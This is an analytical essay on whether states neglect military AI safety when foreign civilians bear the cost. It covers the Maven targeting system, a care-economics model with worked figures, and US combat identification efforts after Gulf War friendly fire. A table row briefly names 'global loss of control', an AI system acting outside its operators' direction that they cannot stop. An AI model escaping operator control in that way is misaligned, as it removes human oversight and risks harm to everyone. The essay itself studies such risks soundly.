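# Who bears the cost when military AI fails, and whether safety is neglected where others pay

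## Which military AI failures are at issue, and on whom do they fall?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks once thought to require human intelligence, such as spotting a tank in drone video, proposing which aircraft should strike it, or aiming a gun at an incoming missile. If a drone's software mistakes another vehicle for an enemy truck, the strike may kill soldiers of the state that sent the drone, or it may kill villagers in a minibus who have no vote in that state and may never get a hearing in its courts. Governments have an obvious reason to prevent errors that kill their own soldiers, but several writers think they work less hard to protect foreign civilians. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and much of it concerns weapons older than modern AI.

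### The systems

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user picks a target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, about ten times as many as they could have struck before it existed. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) now uses the system, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics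 and budgeting. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability in June.

Maven later added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said the models brought a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, though no outsider can check the figure.

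The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what the term means. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on such weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. His example was the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator switches that mode on. A newer example comes from Ukraine, where some attack drones can finish the last kilometre to a target on their own after Russian jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

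American testing rules differ among these systems. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) generally requires senior approval before autonomous weapons are developed and again before they are fielded. It exempts supervised systems used for local defense of bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so most planning and targeting software seems to fall outside it.

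### What counts as a failure

A system fails when it behaves in a way its users neither intended nor expected, or when they act on a wrong output because they trust it. The Pentagon's list of causes begins with human error and faulty interaction between people and machines (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists, writing about the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, adds jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. The feared result is an "unintended engagement", or force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The official definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

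So the American definition of failure covers foreign civilians, but it leaves out civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and the law permitted, however many there are. Those deaths may be a grave harm of military AI, yet more testing would not prevent them, because the system did what its users wanted.

### Shares of the harm

Economists call a cost that one party causes and another bears an externality. For the state whose forces deploy the failed system (the fielding state), the harm divides into a self-borne cost, which falls on that state, its forces or its aims, and an externalized cost, which falls on anyone else and for which the state does not pay. The borne share, written β, is the fraction of the total that the state bears or counts as its own:

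β = self-borne cost ÷ total harm

Suppose a failure does ten units of harm, three of them to the fielding state's own troops and equipment. Then β is 0.3. If the state compensates foreign victims for two more units, β rises to 0.5, and the state has internalized part of the cost. It might make a condolence payment (money for victims or their families with no admission of legal liability), or it might owe compensation under state responsibility, the rule of international law that a state must make reparation for its wrongful acts. Policy can have a similar effect. Since 2022 the US military has had a civilian harm mitigation and response programme, which tries to prevent, investigate and respond to harm to civilians. A government that cares about foreign lives also has a higher β, even if it never compensates anyone, so β is hard to observe from outside. A government that spends on safety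 only what the avoided loss is worth to it will spend less as β falls.

The borne shares in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Type of failure | Immediate victims | Later costs to the fielding state | Borne share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fratricide (killing or wounding one's own or allied forces by mistake) | Own and allied troops | Lost strength and morale, inquiries, strain with allies | High, near 1 when all the victims are its own |
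| Mission failure | Own forces, and anyone they were protecting | Lost battles, wasted money, a weaker deterrent | High |
| Harm to foreign civilians | Civilians and their families | Condolence payments, lost local support, diplomatic and political trouble | Low, unless law or politics raises it |
| Inadvertent escalation (a conflict grows through acts not meant to widen it) | Forces and civilians on both sides, neutral states | Retaliation, a longer or larger war | Middling, and very uneven |
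| Global loss of control (an AI system acts outside its operators' direction, they cannot readily stop it, and the harm spreads worldwide) | Potentially everyone | The state's own part of a worldwide catastrophe | Low as a fraction, though vast in absolute terms |

These are shares, and every row includes both the state's own losses and other people's. An allied soldier killed by friendly fire is partly somebody else's loss. Bombing a clinic can lose a state the war if the population turns against it. The last row is unusual because even a tiny share of a global catastrophe could exceed everything a state might lose in the other four. Protection against such a catastrophe may also be a weakest-link public good, meaning that the party that contributes least sets the level of protection for everyone.

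One error can also fall in several rows. For example, a drone might lose its link, mistake a neutral country's aid convoy for enemy armour and destroy it. The mission fails because the armour it was hunting survives, and the strike kills foreign civilians. If the neutral country responds with force, the error has also accidentally widened the conflict.

### The claim that safety is neglected where others pay

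Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that for an unsafe technology to make the world worse on a large scale, its accidents must typically harm people who do not use it, as they do when a virus escapes from a laboratory. A bridge that might collapse, by contrast, mostly threatens the people who cross it. He illustrated the argument with air travel. People will not fly if the risk of dying in a crash badly outweighs the value of flying. Otherwise they will fly and be better off on average, even though some of them die, so aeroplanes do not make the world worse in either case.

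Even so, Garfinkel worried more about technologies that hurt outsiders while working perfectly than about accidents. He reasoned that the more unsafe a technology is, the less anyone wants to use it, and he saw safety as largely an engineering problem that everybody has some incentive to solve. He expected accidental harm to outsiders to shrink with time, unless an early disaster took away the chance to fix things.

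A critic replied that rivalry can outweigh these incentives. During the Cold War, American policymakers traded accident risk against military readiness when they decided how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air. Several crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though none set off a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want safer arrangements, but it could not build a substitute for the bombers, and the United States violated Denmark's declared nuclear-free zone. The critic also doubted that engineering was the main problem, since organisational culture, maintenance and checklists feature heavily in the histories of famous accidents.

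Garfinkel accepted much of this for weapons of mass destruction. These weapons can be so valuable that their owners accept unusual risks, and much of the danger comes from bad decisions to use them, which better engineering does little to prevent. Their accidents also tend to hurt people other than their owners, because they are designed to hurt others. That last point applies to any weapon that picks its own targets. It is much less clear how far the other points apply to military AI, since few AI systems now in use have anything like the deterrent value of a nuclear bomb.

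In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that armed forces mostly shift the consequences of their errors onto others, while liability makes hospitals and companies slower to adopt untested tools. His examples are taxpayers who fund failed projects, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians who live with the failures of foreign products under a scheme called "Test in Ukraine", and civilians in Gaza, where AI tools helped Israel go from identifying about 50 targets a year to 100 a day.

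The examples are weaker than they look when the question is which losses the fielding state bears. Taxpayers belong to that state, so it bears their losses itself. Ukrainian soldiers are the fielding state's own troops, and foreign manufacturers are the ones shifting risk onto Ukraine. That leaves Gaza, where Sullivan's main point does not depend on error. Lawyers judge proportionality strike by strike, so a longer list of lawful targets can mean many more lawful civilian deaths. Garfinkel worried about this kind of harm, which comes from technology that works. Sullivan also has a point about error, citing military researchers who traced roughly half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. But that figure predates the current generation of AI and doesn't show how hard anyone had tried to prevent those mistakes.

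Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, blames haste. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that states are not in an AI arms race, since by one estimate the Pentagon was spending about 0.7 per cent of its budget on AI research and development. But he fears that states will believe they are in one, cut testing to get ahead and field accident-prone systems. Recent American policy gives him some support. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, and limited repeat safety reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This need not be reckless, because troops without a defence against drones die too. But a wrong shot, unlike delay, may harm people outside one's own side.

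Scharre's best example, however, is evidence against the idea that neglect is concentrated where others bear the harm. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 US service members. The programme cut the tests even though the people at risk were American. If haste is the main problem, safety should suffer in every row of the table.

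### The view that armed forces want weapons that work

Horowitz (2026) holds the opposing view most clearly. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, "Militaries want their systems to work," and reasons that a system with large safety flaws does not work well. He adds that armed forces test their equipment strictly, dislike losing control of powerful weapons and have been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because they find AI systems hard to validate. He told Schneider that commanders and operators whose lives depend on a weapon are "strongly incentivized to get it right".

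This argument is persuasive for fratricide and mission failure, but it is compatible with the claim it is meant to oppose. A commander whose life depends on a weapon has a reason to care whether it hits the enemy and spares friends, but not necessarily an equal reason to care about nearby civilians. Horowitz could answer that the same sensors and training serve both purposes. To some extent they must, since a system that cannot tell a tank from a bus wastes ammunition as well as lives. The disagreement is over how far the two purposes overlap. Horowitz concedes that the incentives on warfighters in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, and he worries more about those leaders trusting AI advice too readily than about rogue drones.

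### What would confirm or refute the claim

The claim worth testing is that, for the same expected harm and the same difficulty of preventing it, a state does less about safety when it bears a smaller share of that harm. The V-22 is a counterexample to the stronger claim that states neglect safety only where others bear the harm.

Two findings would support the claim that states neglect safety when others bear the harm. One is that a state tests, equips and trains much harder to prevent fratricide than to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians, when the likely deaths and the cost of prevention are similar. Better evidence would be a change over time, in which a new law or a political scandal makes the state bear more of the consequences of harming outsiders, and safety work on that harm then increases while other safety work does not. Equal neglect of all the failures in the table would count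 against the claim and suggest haste or immature technology as the cause. Heavy spending to protect outsiders when the state had little to lose by ignoring them would also count against the claim, as would no change in safety work when the state's share of the consequences changed.

A raw count of deaths is weak evidence of whether safety was neglected. Residual harm, the expected harm that remains after the chosen safety spending, can be high because nobody tried to reduce it or because the problem is hard. For example, armies can fit their own vehicles with beacons as part of combat identification (the equipment, procedures and training used to tell friendly forces from others before firing), but they cannot fit beacons to every civilian car.

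The current record on AI is too thin for this comparison. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Those answers suggest patchy safety work, but they do not separate risks to American troops from risks to anyone else. Much of the detail needed to separate them is classified, as Sullivan points out, so the argument has to rely heavily on older weapons with public accident records.

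## Why should it matter who pays?

Economists expect anyone who bears only part of a harm to spend too little on preventing it. The British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, gave the example of a landowner who keeps game and whose rabbits overrun the farm next door. The neighbour suffers the damage, so the landowner has little reason to keep the rabbits down. If the neighbour is also the landowner's tenant, the same damage will lower the rent, which gives the landowner a reason to act.

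Pigou counted war among these costs. If a foreign investment led to a war, or to preparations against one, he wanted that cost deducted before counting the investment as a national gain. He usually proposed taxing whatever harmed outsiders, as with the special taxes on alcohol. Such a tax needs a government with authority over both the distiller and the public. No government has that authority over two states, so much depends on how much safety the state fielding the AI would choose for its own reasons.

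### A model of care

The standard model of that choice comes from the economics of accident law, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys. Someone whose activity might hurt others spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. An injurer who must pay for all the harm faces the same total and so chooses that level of care, while one who pays for less than the full harm takes too little care.

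Shavell applies the model to people who cannot afford to pay. If an injurer owns only y, which is less than h, he minimises x + p(x)y, and the less he owns the less care he takes. States seldom go bankrupt over an accident, but a state that nobody can force to pay is in much the same position. With H for the total harm from a failure and β for the share that the fielding state bears, the state minimises

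x + βp(x)H

To get numbers out of this, p(x) needs a particular shape. A convenient one is

p(x) = p₀e^(−kx)

where p₀ is the chance of failure with no safety spending and k measures how well spending works. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. It therefore lowers the state's expected loss by kβp₀He^(−kx), and the state keeps spending until that saving has shrunk to one dollar. Setting the saving equal to one and solving for x gives

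x* = (1/k) ln(kp₀βH)

Substituting x* into p(x)H gives a residual harm of 1/(kβ). If kp₀βH is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves the state no more than a dollar, so the state spends nothing and the residual harm stays at p₀H.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a targeting system has a 50 per cent chance of one serious failure with no safety spending, and each $1 million of safety work removes about 5 per cent of the remaining risk (k = 0.05). The failure would do $1,000 million of harm. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, says US agencies value an average American life at $10 million or more, so this is roughly a hundred deaths. Every victim has the same value in H, whatever their nationality, and any discount on foreign lives is included in β.

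A state that bears the whole loss spends about $64 million, which cuts the chance of failure to 2 per cent and leaves residual harm of $20 million. If the state bears 10 per cent of the loss, it spends about $18 million, the chance of failure is 20 per cent, and the residual harm is $200 million. If it bears 4 per cent, it spends nothing, and the residual harm is $500 million.

If the state at β = 0.1 spent the missing $46 million, residual harm would fall by $180 million. Other people would receive $162 million of that benefit and the state only $18 million, leaving the state $28 million worse off. A government can therefore neglect outsiders without being careless or badly informed, because it may have calculated correctly but left out most of the harm.

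A defence ministry might not find the problem in its own records either. The state's share of the residual harm is β × 1/(kβ), or 1/k, which is $20 million in all three cases, so a ministry that reviewed only its own expected losses would judge the three systems equally safe.

Spending can be high even when the share is low, because the formula multiplies the share, β, by H, which may be enormous. Jones finds that in most of his scenarios, people who care only about their own lives should want to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. But however much the state spends, it still spends less than it would if it bore full responsibility.

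### Do real organisations behave like this?

Two studies of American companies suggest that companies take less care when others bear the cost. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examined the effects of a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent. The rise appears to have come from lower investment in pollution control, with little sign that the subsidiaries were producing more.

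Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change in the opposite direction. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law made oil and gas drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially. Small firms also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so some of the benefit may have come from a change in who drilled.

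Both results are in the direction the model predicts, but they are little help in estimating the size of the effect, because neither gives a figure that could be converted into the share of costs an army bears. Companies also answer to shareholders and insurers, while a defence ministry answers to politicians who may care about prestige, alliances or winning. Ministries are unlikely to ignore costs altogether, but they could easily respond less strongly than companies did in Texas.

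The fall in Texan production points to a factor missing from the formula for x*, which is how often people do something. Shavell separates this from the care they take each time. Drivers who bore the full cost of their accidents would drive more carefully and also drive less. Likewise, a state that bears little of the harm may both test a targeting system less and use it more. A rule requiring proper care for each strike does not limit the number of strikes. This matters for AI because speed is one of its main attractions. If software halves the error rate per strike but commanders carry out ten times as many strikes, there will be five times as many errors.

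### Pressure to deploy quickly

Paul Scharre attributed unsafe military AI to haste, which fits into the same model. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that safety work takes AI companies time as well as money, and can lose them the advantage of being first. They admit that this advantage is uncertain, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. An armed force may be more averse to delay than a company is, especially if it thinks a war is coming.

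Suppose every dollar of safety work also causes delay that the state would pay d dollars to avoid. A dollar of safety work then costs the state 1 + d dollars, and the state minimises (1 + d)x + βp(x)H. If it still spends anything on safety, it spends ln(1 + d)/k less than before, and the residual harm is (1 + d)/(kβ). The table, in millions of dollars, uses the earlier numbers with d = 1, so delay doubles the cost of safety.

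| Borne share | Spending, no pressure | Residual harm, no pressure | Spending, d = 1 | Residual harm, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 20 | 51 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 40 | 37 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.08 | 14 | 250 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Pressure cuts safety spending by about $14 million in each of the first four rows, so protection for outsiders loses no more dollars than protection for the state's own troops. But $14 million is about a fifth of the budget in the top row and three quarters of it at β = 0.1, and the extra harm rises from $20 million in the top row to $200 million at β = 0.1. The damage is worst at β = 0.08, where pressure ends a programme that was doing some good. At β = 0.04 pressure makes no difference, because there was no spending to cut. Safety spending in the top row would stop entirely only if d reached 24.

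Doubling the price of safety has the same effect on spending as halving β. A hurried state that bears all the harm behaves like an unhurried state that bears half of it, which is why the row for β = 1 under pressure matches the row for β = 0.5 without it. The shortened tests of the V-22 Osprey are consistent with this, since the people at risk were American but the programme was late. One rushed programme therefore cannot show whether poor safety comes from haste or from others bearing the harm. A better comparison would be between two kinds of safety work within the same rushed programme.

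Some of the lost safety spending may not be neglect. When delay leads to soldiers' deaths, as it can with counter-drone weapons, even a government that cared equally about everyone would test less than in peacetime. The case is different if delay only lets a rival get ahead, because much of what one side loses the other gains. In models of races between states, each side's hurry also raises the other's d, which is held fixed here.

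### How much depends on the curve

For any curve on which more spending means less risk, a state that bears a smaller share never spends more, and neither does a state under more pressure, so residual harm never falls in either case. The exact figures, however, depend on the exponential form. Research on cybersecurity budgets has the same problem with the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a firm weighs its security spending against a lower chance of a breach. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the assumed link between spending and breaches as the model's key ingredient. It also notes that the original model is static and cannot help with the timing of investment, a limitation the care model here shares.

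As a check, suppose the chance of failure is p₀/(1 + 0.05x), which starts with the same slope as the exponential curve but flattens faster. Residual harm is then $100 million at β = 1 and about $316 million at β = 0.1, so a tenfold drop in the borne share roughly triples the harm instead of multiplying it by ten. Pressure also no longer cuts spending by the same dollar amount at both shares. With d = 1, spending falls by $29 million at β = 1 and by $9 million at β = 0.1. Pressure still does more damage at the lower share, where it adds $131 million of harm, compared with $41 million at β = 1.

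Jones uses an exponential curve with a floor because some of the risk may be impossible to remove at any level of spending. In his baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of it. If half the risk in the worked example were also impossible to remove, residual harm would be $270 million at β = 1 and $450 million at β = 0.1. A state could therefore spend less than a tenth of what it should, and casualties would less than double. So where the technology is immature, records of spending and testing are better evidence than records of harm.

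The point at which spending reaches zero also depends on the assumed exponential curve, on which the first dollar does only a limited amount of good. Even a fairly indifferent state would take precautions that cost almost nothing, such as a checklist or a map of hospitals. But a test range or a new sensor requires a large outlay all at once, and a state might reject it even at a borne share well above 0.04.

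### When one measure protects several groups

One safety measure can prevent several harms, though the discussion so far has treated each harm as having its own safety budget. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A carmaker that fixes the brakes for its customers' sake also protects pedestrians at no extra cost. Pigou had made the same point about lamps at the doors of private houses, which also light the street.

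Suppose a failure would do $500 million of harm to the state's own troops and another $500 million to foreign civilians, whose losses the state ignores. If a better sensor lowers both risks, the state spends about $51 million to protect its troops, and the expected harm to civilians falls from $250 million to $20 million. If each group needs a separate measure, the state spends the same $51 million on its troops and nothing on the civilians, whose expected harm stays at $250 million. Michael Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work, which implies that most military safety measures protect both groups, as the sensor does. If he is right, civilians may be fairly well protected as a side effect, though the state still spends less than the $64 million that would be best for everyone.

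But the state also chooses which measures to buy. Suppose it can buy either the sensor or beacons that mark its own vehicles, and the sensor is slightly less effective per dollar (k = 0.04). The state's spending and its own expected losses total about $71 million with the beacons and about $83 million with the sensor. It buys the beacons and saves $12 million, but the expected harm to civilians is $225 million higher than with the sensor. Much of combat identification protects one group by marking friendly forces.

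Some measures that protect troops make other people less safe. A gun that fires sooner at anything approaching may save its crew but kill a family in a car. With such measures, a state that cares more about its own troops will do more harm to others. Total military safety spending is therefore a poor guide to how well civilians are protected.

### When a government counts foreign losses

A government may want to spare foreign civilians because it thinks killing them is wrong, or because its own law requires it to. Suppose it bears 4 per cent of the harm itself and counts everyone else's losses at a tenth of the weight of its own. Its β then rises from 0.04 to 0.136. In the worked example, even this modest concern raises spending from nothing to about $24 million and cuts the residual harm from $500 million to $147 million, although no victim receives any money.

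Askell and colleagues usually treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They call this a kind of worst case, because people in companies also care about their effect on others, and motives other than profit rarely work against responsible development. This is less certain in war, where anger at an enemy population, or a feeling that one's own soldiers must always come first, could lead people to give less weight to foreign lives.

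Moral concern also makes the theory harder to test. If a state spends heavily on protecting outsiders, a defender of the theory can always reply that the state's borne share, β, must have been high, so no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test has to estimate β from something other than the safety spending it is supposed to explain, such as payments to victims, legal duties, votes in parliament or the nationality of the people at risk.

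Payments are an imperfect measure, because a law can change behaviour without anyone paying. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if he took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that such a rule can produce full care even when damages are somewhat below the harm, because meeting the standard removes the whole liability. In the worked example, suppose the state would owe a share of the harm only if it had spent less than the required $64 million. It would meet that standard as long as the share was at least about 37 per cent. It would then never pay, so the absence of compensation payments could mean either that the law worked perfectly or that nobody could enforce it.

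The rule is hard for courts to apply because judges would have to know how much care was appropriate and how much the state took, and much of the evidence about military AI is classified. Victims may also have no way to sue. Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that when some injurers escape suits or cannot pay in full, it generally helps to regulate their behaviour directly as well. For armed forces, that might mean a rule that nobody may field a system until it has passed certain tests, whatever its failures would cost the state.

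### Predictions

If the model is roughly right, the evidence on real weapons and armed forces should show the following:

- The gap between what a state does for its own troops and what it does for outsiders is widest where each measure protects only one group.
- Safety work on one kind of harm follows the state's share of it, but a very small increase in that share may have no effect. In the worked example, raising β from 0.01 to 0.03 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 adds $14 million.
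- Urgency reduces safety work of every kind, but work that protects only outsiders disappears first. The model would be in trouble if rushed programmes kept up their protection of outsiders and cut only the protection of their own side.
- Outsiders are safest from faults that also threaten the troops.

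## What did the United States do after friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War?

*Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, reports that American weapons killed 35 of the 148 US troops who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent. Including the wounded, friendly fire caused 107 of 615 American casualties, about 17 per cent. Since the victims were American, the United States bore nearly all the harm, and the care model predicts that it would spend readily to prevent it from happening again.

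The 35 and 148 deaths behind the 24 per cent figure do not include allies. Two American A-10 attack aircraft fired missiles at parked British armoured vehicles in daylight and killed nine soldiers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991).

The incidents listed by the Office of Technology Assessment add up to 24 American deaths from ground fire and 11 from air attack. Seven of the 11 died when a single missile malfunctioned. The Government Accountability Office's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) counts incidents instead of deaths, and classifies 61 per cent as ground-to-ground, 36 per cent as air-to-ground and 3 per cent as ground-to-air.

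Many of the ground incidents involved American tanks firing on other American vehicles at night. In one case, two units were driving in parallel on either side of a gentle rise, with Iraqi infantry between them. The Iraqis fired rocket-propelled grenades at one unit. Tank crews in the other mistook the explosions for the muzzle flashes of Iraqi tanks, fired back and hit the first unit. By Air & Space Forces Magazine's count, American ground fire destroyed 27 US tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, 77 per cent of the Army's equipment losses.

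### Why the old estimate was too low

Before 1991, military writers commonly assumed that friendly fire caused about 2 per cent of casualties. The best-known source was Charles Shrader, an Army officer who studied 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam and in 1982 put the share at slightly less than 2 per cent. But known incidents are a poor guide to the rate, because many are never recorded. Gunners often cannot tell whom they have hit, and those who can may keep quiet to protect their careers. In Vietnam the military filed friendly-fire deaths under "accidental self-destruction" or "misadventure".

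The Office of Technology Assessment relied instead on surveys in which doctors had examined the dead and wounded of particular units. In one American battalion in the Pacific and Burma during the Second World War, friendly fire caused about 14 per cent of casualties. On the Pacific island of Bougainville, it caused 12 per cent of casualties and 24 per cent of the deaths that doctors autopsied. In Vietnam, researchers arrived at 11 per cent even though they counted only wounds from four weapons that almost certainly belonged to the United States or its allies.

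The Gulf War left clearer physical evidence than these earlier wars. Only American tanks there fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave traces on whatever they hit, so investigators could establish who had destroyed a vehicle. Better detection therefore explains part of the apparent jump from 2 to 24 per cent. Much of the rest arose because few Americans died from other causes. If other causes had killed twice as many Americans, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 13 per cent of the total.

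The office suggested that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal, which seems more than its evidence can support. The surveys cover a handful of units, several of them fighting in jungle, and the office concedes that nobody can calculate an accurate overall rate. In mock battles with lasers at the Army's National Training Center, friendly direct fire caused only about 1 per cent of vehicle losses. However, dust can block the lasers, and visiting units lose so heavily to the skilled resident opponents that the friendly share looks small. A rate of 2 per cent is hard to believe, but the data don't show what the rate was.

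The care model assumes that a state knows how much harm it faces. The United States had suffered the harm from its own friendly fire all along, yet for decades it seems to have badly underestimated it. Aircraft had carried electronic identification equipment since the Second World War, but in 1993 the equivalent for tanks was still in development. American tanks cost millions of dollars but had no compasses, because a magnetic compass does not work inside a 60-ton steel box. Most of the military analysts the office interviewed thought that protection against friendly fire on land had received too little attention. So a state that bears a large share of the harm may still spend little on safety if nobody has counted the dead properly.

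### How the remedies work

During the war the armed forces improvised by putting luminescent V-shaped markings and more than 15,000 infrared beacons on vehicles, and the Army hurriedly issued over 7,500 handheld satellite navigation devices. In July 1991 a Pentagon review called the identification measures "only marginally effective". One likely reason is that the beacons were visible through night-vision goggles but not through the thermal sights tank crews used to aim.

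For a lasting solution, the Army turned to question-and-answer identification. An antenna aligned with the gun sends a coded radio query towards the target. If the target is a friendly vehicle with a transponder (a receiver that replies automatically), the transponder checks the code and sends a coded answer, and the gunner holds fire. Both messages must be encrypted, because otherwise an enemy could send false queries to make American vehicles reveal themselves or false answers to pass as a friend. The codes must also change often so that an enemy can't record a genuine message and play it back.

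This method cannot identify a vehicle that does not answer, which may be an enemy, a neutral, an ally without the equipment or an American whose transponder has broken. The system is of little use until nearly every friendly vehicle has a transponder. Sharing it with allies creates another problem, since a temporary partner, as Syria was in 1991, could keep the technology after the alliance ends. Crews may also distrust it. Several pilots told the office that they had switched off their transponders over Vietnam for fear of giving away their position. Tank crews also have little time to use it, because the Army trains them to fire within ten seconds of spotting a target.

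Non-cooperative recognition needs no help from the target. A sensor measures some feature of the target, its signature, and the operator or a computer compares it with the signatures of known types. In the Gulf, a gunner stopped his unit from firing on two vehicles because his thermal sight showed the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles. An aircraft's signature can come from its jet engines, whose spinning blades slightly shift the frequency of the radar waves they reflect, in a pattern that differs from one engine to another.

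This works badly when both sides own the same equipment. Syria fought alongside the Americans with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French aircraft as France. An enemy who learns which feature the sensor relies on can try to disguise it, and smoke or dust may also hide it. Exercises suggested that even with a good system, a few per cent of the targets labelled hostile were friendly. When one side dominates the sky, most of the aircraft are its own, so it can lose as many people to a small rate of error as to the enemy.

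With position reporting, which later became Blue Force Tracking ("blue" is military slang for friendly), each vehicle finds its position by satellite and sends it by radio to the others, whose screens show it on a map. In one version that the office described, a tank's computer would calculate a target's coordinates from its range and direction and compare them with the list of friendly positions. A match would be a warning not to fire, but it could not prove that the target was the friend, because with errors of dozens of metres the friend might be behind nearby trees. If nothing matched, the target could still be a friend with a broken radio.

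These methods deal with different mistakes. A study of 18 friendly-fire cases at the National Training Center found that in half of them, the shooter needed to know where a neighbouring unit was, and in another third, where a single stray vehicle was. Only a sixth would have required a device to identify the particular target. Position reporting also helps a commander move troops and coordinate attacks, while an identification transponder does little except prevent friendly fire. An army that cared only about winning would still have reasons to buy position reporting.

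### What the United States planned and what it paid for

The Army wanted a first system in the field within about five years and a better one in seven years or more. For the first, it chose question-and-answer equipment that used millimetre waves, which are radio waves that pass through dust better than a laser does. It limited the purchase to $100 million, enough to equip about 1,500 vehicles. GAO objected in 1993 that the Army might have to discard this equipment if it did not fit the later system, and that the purchase would equip too few vehicles for a large operation.

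The plans grew but became no better coordinated. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) reported that the Army and the Navy were developing separate systems on different technologies, at a possible cost of more than $4 billion, and had not fully worked out how to make them work together. The Army also intended to buy 115 more of its near-term sets for over $23 million, about $200,000 each, although its own officials doubted the system was affordable.

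By the time of GAO's 2001 audit, the Army's project was called the Battlefield Combat Identification System. The table separates money the Army had obligated (legally committed) from money that was only planned or estimated.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term systems for about 1,500 vehicles (1993) | Up to $100 million | Planned |
| Army and Navy systems together (1995) | Over $4 billion | Estimate of possible cost |
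| 115 more near-term sets (1995) | Over $23 million | Planned |
| Battlefield Combat Identification System, up to fiscal year 2000 | $132.4 million | Obligated |
| The rest of its development and 1,169 sets for one division, 2001 to 2007 | $86.5 million | Planned |
| The Army's full goal of 16,414 sets | $918.5 million | Unfunded |

The last three amounts total about $1.14 billion, so nearly a decade after the war the Army had committed about 12 per cent of what the full system would cost. *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) lists equipment used in Iraq in 2003, including satellite positions on digital maps, radar beacons, thermal panels and reflective tape on helmets, but not this system. The Army probably never fielded it widely.

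GAO put much of the blame on poor coordination. The Pentagon had no common architecture, a blueprint showing which identification systems the services need and how they will exchange information. A first attempt in 1994 left out soldiers on foot, and the services never adopted it. In 2000 military planners began work on a $10 million analysis to support a new blueprint. They wanted the Army to lead it, but by mid-2001 the only money budgeted was $2 million from the Air Force. The Army also asked the Marines to sign an agreement to cooperate on battlefield identification, but the Marines declined, saying a new NATO standard made it unnecessary.

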